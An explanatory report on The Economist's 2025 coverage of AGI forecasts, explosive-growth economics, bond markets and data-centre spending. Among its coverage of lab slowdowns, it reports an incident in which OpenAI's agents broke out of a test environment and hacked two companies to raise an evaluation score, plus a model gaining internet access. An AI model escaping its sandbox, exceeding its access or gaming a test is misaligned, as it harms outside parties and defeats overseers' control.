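# The Economist on AGI, explosive growth and the US–China AI race in 2025

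## What did The Economist publish about AGI in 2025, and which forecasts prompted it?

*The Economist* is a British weekly, founded in 1843 and read by many policymakers and investors, that covers politics, business, science and above all economics. Almost all its articles are unsigned, including its leaders and briefings. A leader is an editorial that states the paper's own view. A briefing is a long report that explains one subject, and its writers can set out an argument in full without committing the paper to it.

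In 2025 The Economist took up a claim common in Silicon Valley, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was only a few years away. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. Neither term has a settled definition, and Fortune (2025) called superintelligence "a vague term". Much of the disagreement over dates comes from people defining the terms differently. The descriptions of the articles here rely on public summaries and other people's accounts.

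The main items of 2025 came in this order:

- January: Zanny Minton Beddoes, the paper's editor, interviewed Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in Davos during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting. Zurich Insurance's *Dario Amodei in conversation with Zanny Minton Beddoes* (2025) lists American leadership, export controls and energy use among the topics. Zurich sponsored the session.
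- From late January: coverage of DeepSeek, a Chinese lab whose cheap and capable model surprised its American rivals.
- July 23: a profile of Anthropic, followed by a podcast with Amodei as a guest, The Economist's *Artificial intelligentsia*.
- July 26: the cover package "The economics of superintelligence", made up of one leader and two briefings.
- September: articles on the investment boom in data centres.

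### The argument of the July package

The leader opened with a reason for scepticism, in a passage that Irving Wladawsky-Berger quotes on his blog: for most of history, the safest prediction has been that things will carry on much as they are. But technology bosses now expected AI to beat the average person at all cognitive tasks within a few years. The Economist argued that even people who think the bosses are probably wrong should work out what their forecast would mean, because AI that capable would change the economy as much as anything ever has.

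This argument rests on the stakes. Someone who thinks AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving by 2030 should still want to know what it would do to jobs and savings, much as a homeowner who expects no fire buys insurance. But anyone can attach enormous stakes to an idle prophecy, so the argument also needs some reason to think the odds are more than negligible. The growth briefing in the same issue noted that, for most of a decade, AI had passed benchmarks sooner than forecasters expected. That is a decent reason, though beating forecasts on tests is weaker evidence about whole jobs. The briefing also set a much lower bar for AGI than the leader did, requiring it to outperform "most people at most desk jobs" rather than the average human at everything.

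The other briefing dealt with safety. In the newsletter that The Economist sent out with the issue, Minton Beddoes said the briefing considered catastrophic scenarios, including terrorists using AI to build bioweapons and a misbehaving AI escaping control and outwitting humanity. She added, from her own conversations, that many AI pioneers were "privately nervous" about the rush to more powerful models, but that none of them felt able to slow down. Many in the field believe that the first company or country to reach superintelligence will gain a lead nobody can close. On that view, caution looks like the surest way to lose, so each lab hurries whatever its leaders think of the danger. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every player would prefer that all slow down but does worse by slowing alone.

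Senior AI researchers have also expressed these fears publicly, which is stronger evidence than one editor's report of unnamed people. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".

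### The forecasts behind it

The newsletter names no forecasters, mentioning only that many of the people building these systems expected AGI within a handful of years and that "some reckon by 2027". Amodei is the most likely of those who expected it by 2027. Minton Beddoes interviewed him and Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, in Paris in 2025, and restated their forecasts to them at Davos in January 2026. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei had predicted that by 2026 or 2027 a model would match Nobel laureates in many fields at anything a person can do. Hassabis had given a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive capabilities by the end of the decade.

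Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made a bolder but vaguer forecast. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post published on June 10, 2025, about six weeks before the July issue, he wrote, "Humanity is close to building digital superintelligence". The post doesn't define superintelligence or give a date for it, but it predicts smaller advances, with 2026 likely to bring systems that can "figure out novel insights" and 2027 perhaps bringing robots that do tasks in the real world. The first prediction has come true. According to Axios, OpenAI revealed in September 2026 that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

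Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter by its head, Mark Zuckerberg, cannot have prompted the package because it is dated July 30, four days after the issue. Wladawsky-Berger nevertheless mentions Zuckerberg alongside Altman in his account of the issue. In the letter, Zuckerberg wrote that developing superintelligence "is now in sight". He based this claim on Meta having begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and described the improvement as slow but undeniable.

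At Davos neither Amodei nor Hassabis changed his forecast much. Amodei doubted that his date would turn out to be "that far off". He argued that models good at coding and AI research help to build better models, which speeds up development. Some engineers at Anthropic had already stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. Amodei guessed that in six to 12 months a model might do most or all of a software engineer's work from end to end. He acknowledged that AI could not speed up some parts of the process, such as chip manufacturing and the time a training run takes.

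Hassabis accepted the mechanism for coding and mathematics, where answers are quick to check. In much of natural science, checking an answer requires an experiment. He also doubted that existing systems could come up with the question or hypothesis, which he called the highest level of scientific creativity, and suspected that "one or two missing ingredients" remained.

Amodei attributed the gap between his forecast and Hassabis's to how quickly AI takes over the coding used to build better AI. Part of the gap also comes from their definitions. Hassabis counts robotics as part of AGI. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reported that in the same week he asked for every human cognitive capability, "and I mean all", up to the creativity of the most celebrated scientists and artists. Current systems were "nowhere near" that standard.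 A model that did Nobel-level work on a computer but could not run a robot would nearly meet Amodei's description but not Hassabis's.

Amodei's guess about software can be partly checked. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that by June 2026 models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. That is less than an engineer's whole job, and the 12 months he allowed end in January 2027.

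### The sceptics, and what later models did to their case

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta in November 2025, told a Davos audience that large language models, the technology behind all the leading systems, would never reach human-level intelligence. In his view, they succeed because language is easy. He argues that they lack a "world model", an internal picture good enough to predict an action's effects, and that training on more text will not supply one. Kahn notes that LeCun left Meta partly because it was pursuing only language models.

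The sceptics' best-known experiment came from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Because problems from the standard mathematics tests may have been in the training data, the researchers used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and ten need 1,023. A simulator checked every move. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and each made 25 attempts at each level of difficulty.

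On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. Past a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they had plenty of room left. Giving them an explicit algorithm for the solution did not help. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this as a basic limit on how such models scale. Christopher Mims, a *Wall Street Journal* columnist, used the paper to argue that superintelligent AI was not about to take over.

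*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose human author credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, appeared within the month. It argued that the test confused reasoning with the ability to write out long answers. Long solutions run into output limits, and some of the puzzles had no solution, so a model would fail them however well it reasoned. The reply is right about the impossible puzzles. Output limits explain less, because the Apple team saw models reduce their effort well before they reached the limit. The reply answers that models have some awareness of their own limits. Perhaps they do, but from outside it is hard to tell a model that stops early for that reason from one that doesn't know how to continue.

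Much of the Apple result can stand as a description of the models of early 2025, but it has not lasted as evidence of a ceiling. A proof of a Millennium Prize problem is a long chain of exact steps in which one bad step can invalidate the proof, and the paper found that these models could not sustain such a chain. Proofs are much less relevant to LeCun's point, which is about the physical world.

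### Where the forecasts stood in late 2026

Altman set no date for superintelligence in 2025, but in July 2026 he spoke as if the matter were nearly settled. Fortune (2026) reported that he was looking, for the first time in more than a decade, past superintelligence to whatever comes after it.

By September, Axios reported, OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, were openly invoking the arrival of AGI. That claim is easier to make under OpenAI's definition, which is AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, than under Hassabis's, which allows no gaps. In January, by Kahn's account, Hassabis still put AGI five to ten years away.

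In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predict when a narrower milestone will arrive. This is the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. All of them now expect it in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In August the most bullish of them had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds because of an estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, the loop Amodei described at Davos has begun. But the estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times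 the old pace. A superhuman AI researcher also need only be good at one job, so its arrival would not by itself meet Hassabis's standard.

### Could a lab slow down?

At Davos, Amodei said he wished Hassabis's longer timeline were the right one. "Well, you could just slow down", Minton Beddoes replied. Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement for both sides to slow would be very hard to enforce. He argued that if America stopped selling advanced chips to China, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and the two of them could work that out.

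On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The breach resembled, on a smaller scale, the escape scenario in the safety briefing. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

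A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading labs published a joint statement. Nolan (2026) reported the early count of signatures in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and the total later reached 1,386, including Amodei, Pachocki and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Minton Beddoes had written nearly the same thing a year before. The signatories asked the American government to back an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

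OpenAI then paused twice more. On August 18 it halted some frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early signs that a coming model, Astra, might cross the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Axios put that pause at two weeks. By September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. The company again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. During that halt it also held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest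 model over security concerns*.

Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30, though no accident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph in which Amodei made the announcement. Anthropic had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

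Labs can therefore slow down, so the newsletter's remark that none of them felt able to no longer holds as written, though the slowdown may have little effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, ran Anthropic's delay through the AI Futures Project's model and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, a figure he thinks is slightly too low. The delay holds up one training run while the rest of the research continues. Anthropic will also, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. If it did this throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. The 60 to 90 day waiting period that Amodei wants in law would delay it by about two months. All these estimates come from one group's model, with wide uncertainty, and the group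 openly wants a longer pause.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build it first. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, had put the point more bluntly in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower work, far more than that lead allows, so it would probably require an agreement with China.

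## What would explosive growth do to output, wages and markets?

Outside the Beltway's *A bullish view of AI that's not so bullish* quotes the opening of the growth briefing in The Economist's July issue, *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?*, which puts growth in world output before 1700 at 0.1% a year. At that rate the economy takes almost 700 years to double, compared with about 23 years at today's rate of roughly 3%. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, the briefing says the "evangelists of Silicon Valley" expect AGI to raise growth to 20-30% a year or more. Output would double in 3.8 years at 20% and in 2.6 years at 30%. A decade of 30% growth would multiply output by nearly 14, compared with an increase of about a third at 3%.

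### How machines could speed up growth

In today's economy, production mostly requires both workers and machines. A haulage firm with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh lorry. Because each extra machine adds less than the one before, lasting growth has to come from technology that makes workers more productive. In rich countries, that technology has improved by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

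If machines can do everything workers do, the eleventh lorry can drive itself. Trammell and Korinek's survey of the theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), gives output in this case as Y = AK + BL, where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are how much each machine and each worker produces. The hundredth machine then adds as much output as the first. If each machine produces half its own value in a year, people reinvest 60% of output, and 5% of machines wear out each year, the number of machines grows by 25% a year (0.6 × 0.5 − 0.05) once they make nearly everything. Output then grows at the same rate, even without new inventions.

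Growth settles at that rate if A is fixed, but accelerates if A keeps rising, whether the improvements come from AI or from human engineers.

Automating research while people still do the production is a less certain route to explosive growth. Ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so extra research effort has to outrun the difficulty. For research that feeds on itself to make growth explode, the ratio between the two must be above one. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one-third for the whole economy, but also figures above one for software and of about five for semiconductors. Even the low estimate allows a temporary surge. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers, and that capacity has been doubling every ten months.

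Natural resources are the obvious limit on growth, since nobody can manufacture land. They account for less than 5% of income today. If that share held, under Trammell and Korinek's formula a 1% annual improvement in technology would produce 20% growth after full automation, compared with about 1.5% before. Growth would stop accelerating, but at a rate similar to Silicon Valley's forecasts.

### A model that wanted $25 trillion

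Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, modelled this mechanism numerically in its technical paper *GATE* (2025). In the model, investment buys computing power to train and run AI. The AI takes over a growing share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. An imaginary planner with perfect foresight chooses how much to invest each year to maximize the value of a typical household's consumption over time.

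Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that this planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, and much of that would go to AI under full automation, so the planner would spend almost any amount to bring full automation forward. Growth passes 20% once AI can do 30% of tasks, and 30% once it can do between 50% and 70% of tasks.

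In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. So they added three assumptions that slow growth: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt how far automation can go, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three, growth still reached 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks. The first two reduced the initial investment only to about 15% of world output.

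Investment is the GATE prediction that anyone could check in 2025, and it was roughly a hundred times Epoch AI's own estimate of spending at the time. Potlogea and Ho conclude that the world may be investing too little, but the gap seems at least as good a reason to doubt the model. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement of the model, gives a slightly lower figure of nearly $20 trillion, calls it unrealistic, and attributes it to the assumption that AI can replace people in every task without needing robots. The model also has errors in the other direction, because it leaves out progress in every technology except AI.

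### Why many economists expect far less

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, expects AI to add a total of no more than about 1% to American output over a decade. Wladawsky-Berger writes that the estimate depends on the share of tasks AI will take over in that time, which Acemoglu puts at under 5%. If those tasks make up 5% of the economy's costs and AI makes them a fifth cheaper, the gain is 1%.

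*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) tabulates published estimates of AI's boost to growth, including 0.25-0.6% in an OECD paper, 0.29% in a European Central Bank paper and 30% in one from Epoch AI. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Acemoglu's 5% is an assumption about the first decade of a tool, and it is the part of his estimate that faster progress would be most likely to change.

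An economist can expect much more automation than that and still doubt explosive growth, because tasks that are essential and hard to automate are weak links that hold back everything else. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) retells an example used by the growth economist Charles Jones. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle, and better engines would not have saved it. Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* makes the same point about computers. People now have 100 million times as many transistors in a desktop computer as they had in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive.

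The task model in Trammell and Korinek's survey shows how strong this brake is. Imagine an economy of many equally important tasks. Machines do a share b of them, free and in unlimited quantity, and workers spread themselves over the rest. With GATE's default setting for how poorly one task substitutes for another, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − b)^2.54:

| Share of tasks automated | Output compared with no automation |
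|---|---|
| 5% | 1.14 times |
| 30% | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times |
| 90% | about 350 times |

Unlimited free labour in 30% of tasks therefore makes the economy two and a half times as big, but this gain happens only once. If it happens over five years, growth is about 20% a year, which helps to explain GATE's results. Over 30 years, growth is about 3% a year. Even with weak links, the economy can grow very fast for a short time if firms put the machines to work quickly, but growth can stay explosive only if machines take over nearly all tasks.

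Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that growth would accelerate so quickly. In the briefing, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), he says that the stronger AI gets, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you". He suggests that these factors could include energy, regulation, data, sluggish institutions and human stupidity. Even a superintelligence might run out of useful ideas to find. On this point the briefing quotes a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion and others, which compares AI to helping fishermen without changing the pond.

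Aghion's pond threatens the acceleration of growth more than growth itself, because machines that can build more machines with known technology would still multiply at a steady rate. Energy doesn't look like an early limit either, since humanity uses it at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. On tasks that only people can do, Trammell and Korinek reply that human abilities are finite, so a machine with all of them could do any new job that people invent for themselves. The reply to Cowen's point about institutions is the weakest. If the law requires a human judge, a better machine doesn't speed up the court, and GATE's technical paper lists such rules among the bottlenecks it leaves out.

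Jones and Christopher Tonetti have also estimated the effect of weak links. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, output in their model is only 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Coey objects that nothing in the model is particular to AI and that a growth economist of ten years ago would recognise its building blocks. That doesn't make the model wrong, but its dates are far too late if AI takes over tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

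### What happens to wages

In most of these models, workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, yet their wages can still rise. Trammell and Korinek show that the outcome depends on how completely AI replaces people.

If AI replaces human labour only in part, people remain relatively better at some things. As machines multiply and people stay scarce, human work becomes more valuable and average wages climb quickly. The survey compares this to immigration by workers with different skills. Natives gain as a group, though those whose jobs most resemble the newcomers' may lose.

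If AI fully replaces people, no employer will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. Wages then stagnate or grow at their old pace. Suppose workers earn 60 and machine owners earn 40. If the owners' income grows a hundredfold while wages stay the same, labour's share of income falls from 60% to about 1.5%.

Wages could also fall. Investors may find robots more profitable than the lorries and tools that people use, and so leave each worker with less equipment. Scarce land lowers wages further. If machines are perfect substitutes for people and both need land, wages fall towards zero as the number of machines grows.

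Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulated the path to full automation and found that wages rise and then fall. As long as some tasks need people, automation moves workers into those tasks, where their labour is scarce. That scarcity ends once machines can do every task. Rising wages are therefore poor evidence that workers will do well in the end. How far wages would fall is much less certain, and Korinek conjectures that people will still pay for human childcare, sport and religious services.

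### Interest rates and share prices

The real interest rate, r, is the interest rate minus inflation, and faster growth should raise it. Someone who lends a dollar for a year gives up a dollar of spending now for 1 + r dollars' worth next year. If consumption grows at rate g, the lender will be richer by then and will value an extra dollar less. Economists usually assume that this value falls by γ% for every 1% rise in consumption, so a high γ means a strong wish to smooth consumption over time. Impatience lowers the value of next year's spending a little more, at rate ρ. Interest has to make up for both, so r = ρ + γg.

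Shares follow from the same rule. If dividends grow as fast as the economy for ever, the price of a share divided by its yearly dividend is 1/(r − g). Faster growth raises future dividends, but it also raises the rate at which investors discount them. With ρ at 1%:

| | Growth | Real interest rate | Price/dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 2% | 3% | 100 |
| γ = 1 | 20% | 21% | 100 |
| γ = 2 | 2% | 5% | 33 |
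| γ = 2 | 20% | 41% | under 5 |

The two effects cancel out when γ is 1. Explosive growth raises share prices relative to dividends when γ is below 1, and cuts them by about 86% when it is 2. Economists have not settled on the value of γ, so high share prices are weak evidence of whether investors expect explosive growth.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, concluded that interest rates are the better gauge. They pointed out that fear of extinction should raise rates as well, because people save less when they think they may not live to spend the money. In the formula, this risk adds to ρ. Low long-term real rates would then be evidence that investors expect neither utopia nor catastrophe soon. America's ten-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022.

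Their evidence for the rule comes from inflation-linked bonds and from surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. Across their comparisons, real rates rose by about half a point on average when expected growth rose by one percentage point. That is weaker than either case in the table, but a jump in growth from 2% to 20% would still lift rates by nine points. The fit is loose, and many things besides growth move interest rates. The theory has exceptions too. Greater uncertainty makes people save more, which pushes rates down. A stream of new products might also push rates down, if it keeps an extra dollar as valuable to the rich as to the poor.

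### How bond investors reacted to new models

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied how bond yields responded to AI news. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term American government bonds fell after these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if the new models had raised expectations of growth.

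The falls came mainly around the 17 "good news" releases, when forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, brought forward their estimate for the arrival of general AI. Yields changed little around the other 13. The statistical evidence is decent for such a small sample. Across all the releases, the result over 15 trading days either side remains significant after correcting for testing many bonds at once, but the 30-day result does not. For the 17 "good news" releases, the results for both windows remain significant in the main test.

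Read through a simple version of the interest-rate rule, the average release cut expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited plenty by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases the growth effect would add up to almost 1.5 points, which is hard to believe of good news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations:

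- Caleb Maresca argues that AI may enrich the owners of risky assets while the people whose saving sets bond yields expect to lose out. In Maresca's model, Blockworks reports, the risk-free rate falls to near zero as growth rises from 2% to 11%. Another paper by Maresca finds that a race to buy a claim on AI's future earnings would push rates up.
- Ricardo Caballero suggests that the gains go to wealthy households, which save more of what they get and so drive rates down.
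- Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose, with Hanno Lustig, that growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. But the price of insurance against an American default barely moved around most of these releases, which counts against this.

Daniel Björkegren, building on an earlier version of the study, found that yields rose after the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rather than falling. Perhaps investors expect the gains from free models to spread more widely. But Andrews and Farboodi got similar results after adding Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open-weight, so it will take more releases to establish whether yields respond differently to open-weight models.

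The briefing concluded that markets were "very far from pricing in explosive growth". That still looks right for the level of interest rates. In March 2026 Basil Halperin, one of the economists behind the interest-rate argument, was still explaining why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in rates, in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). By August, Federal Reserve policymakers were also debating AI's effect on rates, as Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note.

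Investors' beliefs are harder to infer. They do seem to react to AI, and if Maresca's first model is right, low rates are compatible with very fast growth. A small chance of explosive growth would also be hard to detect in rates. With γ at 1, a 5% chance of 20% growth, and 2% growth otherwise, raises the real rate by less than one percentage point. Bond prices are decent evidence that investors don't think explosive growth is the most likely outcome, but much weaker evidence that they dismiss it.

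### What economic statistics can reveal

If machines were already replacing workers on a large scale, national statistics should eventually show faster growth, a falling labour share and computers making up a rising share of the capital stock. William Nordhaus, another Nobel laureate, tested for these signs and found little evidence of a coming explosion. Trammell and Korinek report that extending the tests to 2025 does not change the result. Growth was not rising, and any gains in capital's share were modest and could easily be explained by other causes.

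Faster GDP growth alone would be weak evidence that AI is replacing workers, because building data centres adds to GDP whether or not it does. Output per hour is a better guide, though it rises and falls with the business cycle. A falling labour share is consistent with automation, but also with a period of high profits. Several years of unusually fast productivity growth together with a falling labour share would be stronger evidence.

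Even then, the statistics might come too late. Trammell and Korinek point out that if AI automates research before it automates much else, the theory predicts an almost sudden jump with little warning in ordinary economic data. Steady GDP figures therefore cannot rule out such a jump, and anyone who expects one needs evidence from inside the AI companies, such as METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's research is moving.

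## Was the spending on data centres a sound bet?

In September 2025 The Economist turned from AGI's possible economic effects to the money companies were already spending on it. One article was titled "What if the AI stockmarket blows up?" The leader in the September 13th issue was listed in the contents as "What if the $3trn AI investment boom goes wrong?" Its subheading said that many investors would lose their money even if AI lived up to its promise.

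Investors have lost money before on technologies that proved useful. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) retells the usual story of Britain in the 1840s, when railway shares rose to silly levels and some investors lost heavily, but the country got its railways. In the 1990s, telecoms companies were right that the internet would be huge, but they laid fibre-optic cable in the belief that traffic was growing tenfold every year. It was only doubling, according to Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* Over three years, traffic would grow a thousandfold at the first rate but only eightfold at the second. Several cable companies went bankrupt, and the survivors lost 90% or more of their peak value.

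A third article, *The murky economics of the data-centre investment boom*, has the subheading "How similar is it to the 1990s telecoms bubble?" (Jayakumar, 2025). Gautam Bhandari, an investor who spoke to The Economist for the article, saw a risk that innovation would outpace the life of the assets, according to his firm (I Squared Capital, 2025).

The blog Daily Planet quotes The Economist as saying that AI was bringing in about $50bn a year, while the bank Morgan Stanley forecast $2.9trn of investment in data centres between 2025 and 2028. Comparing one year's revenue with four years' investment exaggerates the gap, but average annual investment would still be more than 14 times the revenue.

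### Money spent and money announced

Some of the largest data-centre spending figures of 2025 were only announced plans. Sam Altman announced Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, as a $500bn plan (Daily Maverick, 2025). By late September OpenAI had signed broad agreements with SoftBank, Oracle and Nvidia that implied $1trn of capital spending, though its annual revenue was just $13bn, according to *Observations on the data centre investment boom* (gulzar05, 2025). OpenAI was due to pay Oracle $300bn for computing by 2030 but did not yet have the money. Nvidia planned to invest $100bn in OpenAI, which planned to buy more Nvidia chips, so adding up the announcements counts some of the money twice.

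Capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power supply, is a better guide to what companies did. The plans for 2025 come from KQED's *AI Reshapes the Economy and Roils Geopolitics, Even as GPT-5 Fizzles*. The 2026 figures are the companies' October guidance, collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

| | Planned for one fiscal year, mid-2025 | Expected for 2026 |
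|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $105bn | $220bn |
| Microsoft | $100bn | $170bn |
| Alphabet | $85bn | $195-205bn |
| Meta | $70bn | $135-145bn |
| Total | $360bn | $720-740bn |

The four firms soon exceeded the spending planned for 2025. Fitzgerald's growth figures imply that they spent about $114bn in the third quarter of 2025 alone, compared with about $250bn in the whole of 2024. Even so, their spending was tiny next to the $25trn in Epoch AI's GATE model.

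### How long does a chip earn money?

Suppose a company spends $100bn on data centres. It spends half on chips, which it writes off over four years, and half on buildings, which it writes off over 20. The chips cost $12.5bn a year and the buildings $2.5bn, so revenue must cover $15bn a year before the company pays for power, staff and interest. If the chips last only three years, revenue must cover about $19bn a year.

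The real firms depend even more on how long their equipment lasts. Servers and networking gear made up about 65% of Alphabet's technical investment in the third quarter of 2026, and Alphabet generally writes them off over six years. With that mix, the $100bn costs about $12.6bn a year if the equipment lasts six years and the buildings last 20. If the equipment lasts three years, the cost rises to $23.4bn a year.

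The Economist examined these write-off periods in another September article, *The $4trn accounting puzzle at the heart of the AI cloud*, which DSHR (2025), in *Depreciation*, quotes at length. Microsoft had extended the write-off period for its servers from four years to six in 2022, and Alphabet did the same in 2023. Amazon and Oracle went from five years to six in 2024, though Amazon later moved some equipment back to five. Meta settled on five and a half. Meanwhile, Nvidia had started releasing a new chip every year. Its boss, Jensen Huang, joked that once the latest generation shipped in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the previous generation.

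The Economist calculated how shorter lives would affect the five companies' combined market value, assuming a constant ratio of market value to pre-tax profit. A three-year life would reduce it by $780bn and a two-year life by $1.6trn. Huang's remark, taken literally, implies a reduction of $4trn, or a third. These figures probably overstate what shareholders would lose, because the companies publish their write-off periods and investors may already allow for them.

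A chip's economic life lasts as long as it earns more than it costs to run. DSHR, whose author was at Nvidia in its early days, points out that this can end well before the chip breaks, because newer chips do the same work with less electricity. Nvidia's B200 cost about $50,000 when it came out in late 2024. By September 2025 the lowest rent was $2.80 an hour. At that rate, a chip in constant use takes two years to earn back its price, before any other costs. The big cloud companies, however, had hardly cut their rents.

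Evidence from 2026 favours the longer estimates of chips' useful lives. Anthropic told investors that computing power bought on short commitments "currently costs significantly more" than power bought under multi-year deals, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Flexibility usually costs extra, but a large premium also suggests that capacity is scarce, and during a shortage customers will pay to use even old chips. That could change when the capacity now on order arrives.

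### How a bust would spread

A bust might begin with a few quarters of disappointing revenue. Share prices would fall first, and they can fall fast, as Nvidia's did in a single day in January 2025. In an article for The Economist, Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the IMF, estimated that a crash on the scale of the dotcom bust would wipe out more than $20trn of American household wealth and $15trn held by foreigners. *When it all comes crashing down*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports her estimate and a Gallup survey in which 62% of Americans said they owned shares.

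Households that lose wealth spend less, and companies delay investment when sales weaken. The New World adds that tax receipts also fall, leaving governments less able to help. If households cut spending by three cents for every dollar of wealth lost, a $20trn loss would reduce spending by $600bn a year, or about 2% of American GDP. The three-cent figure is an assumption, but it illustrates how a fall in share prices could hurt the wider economy.

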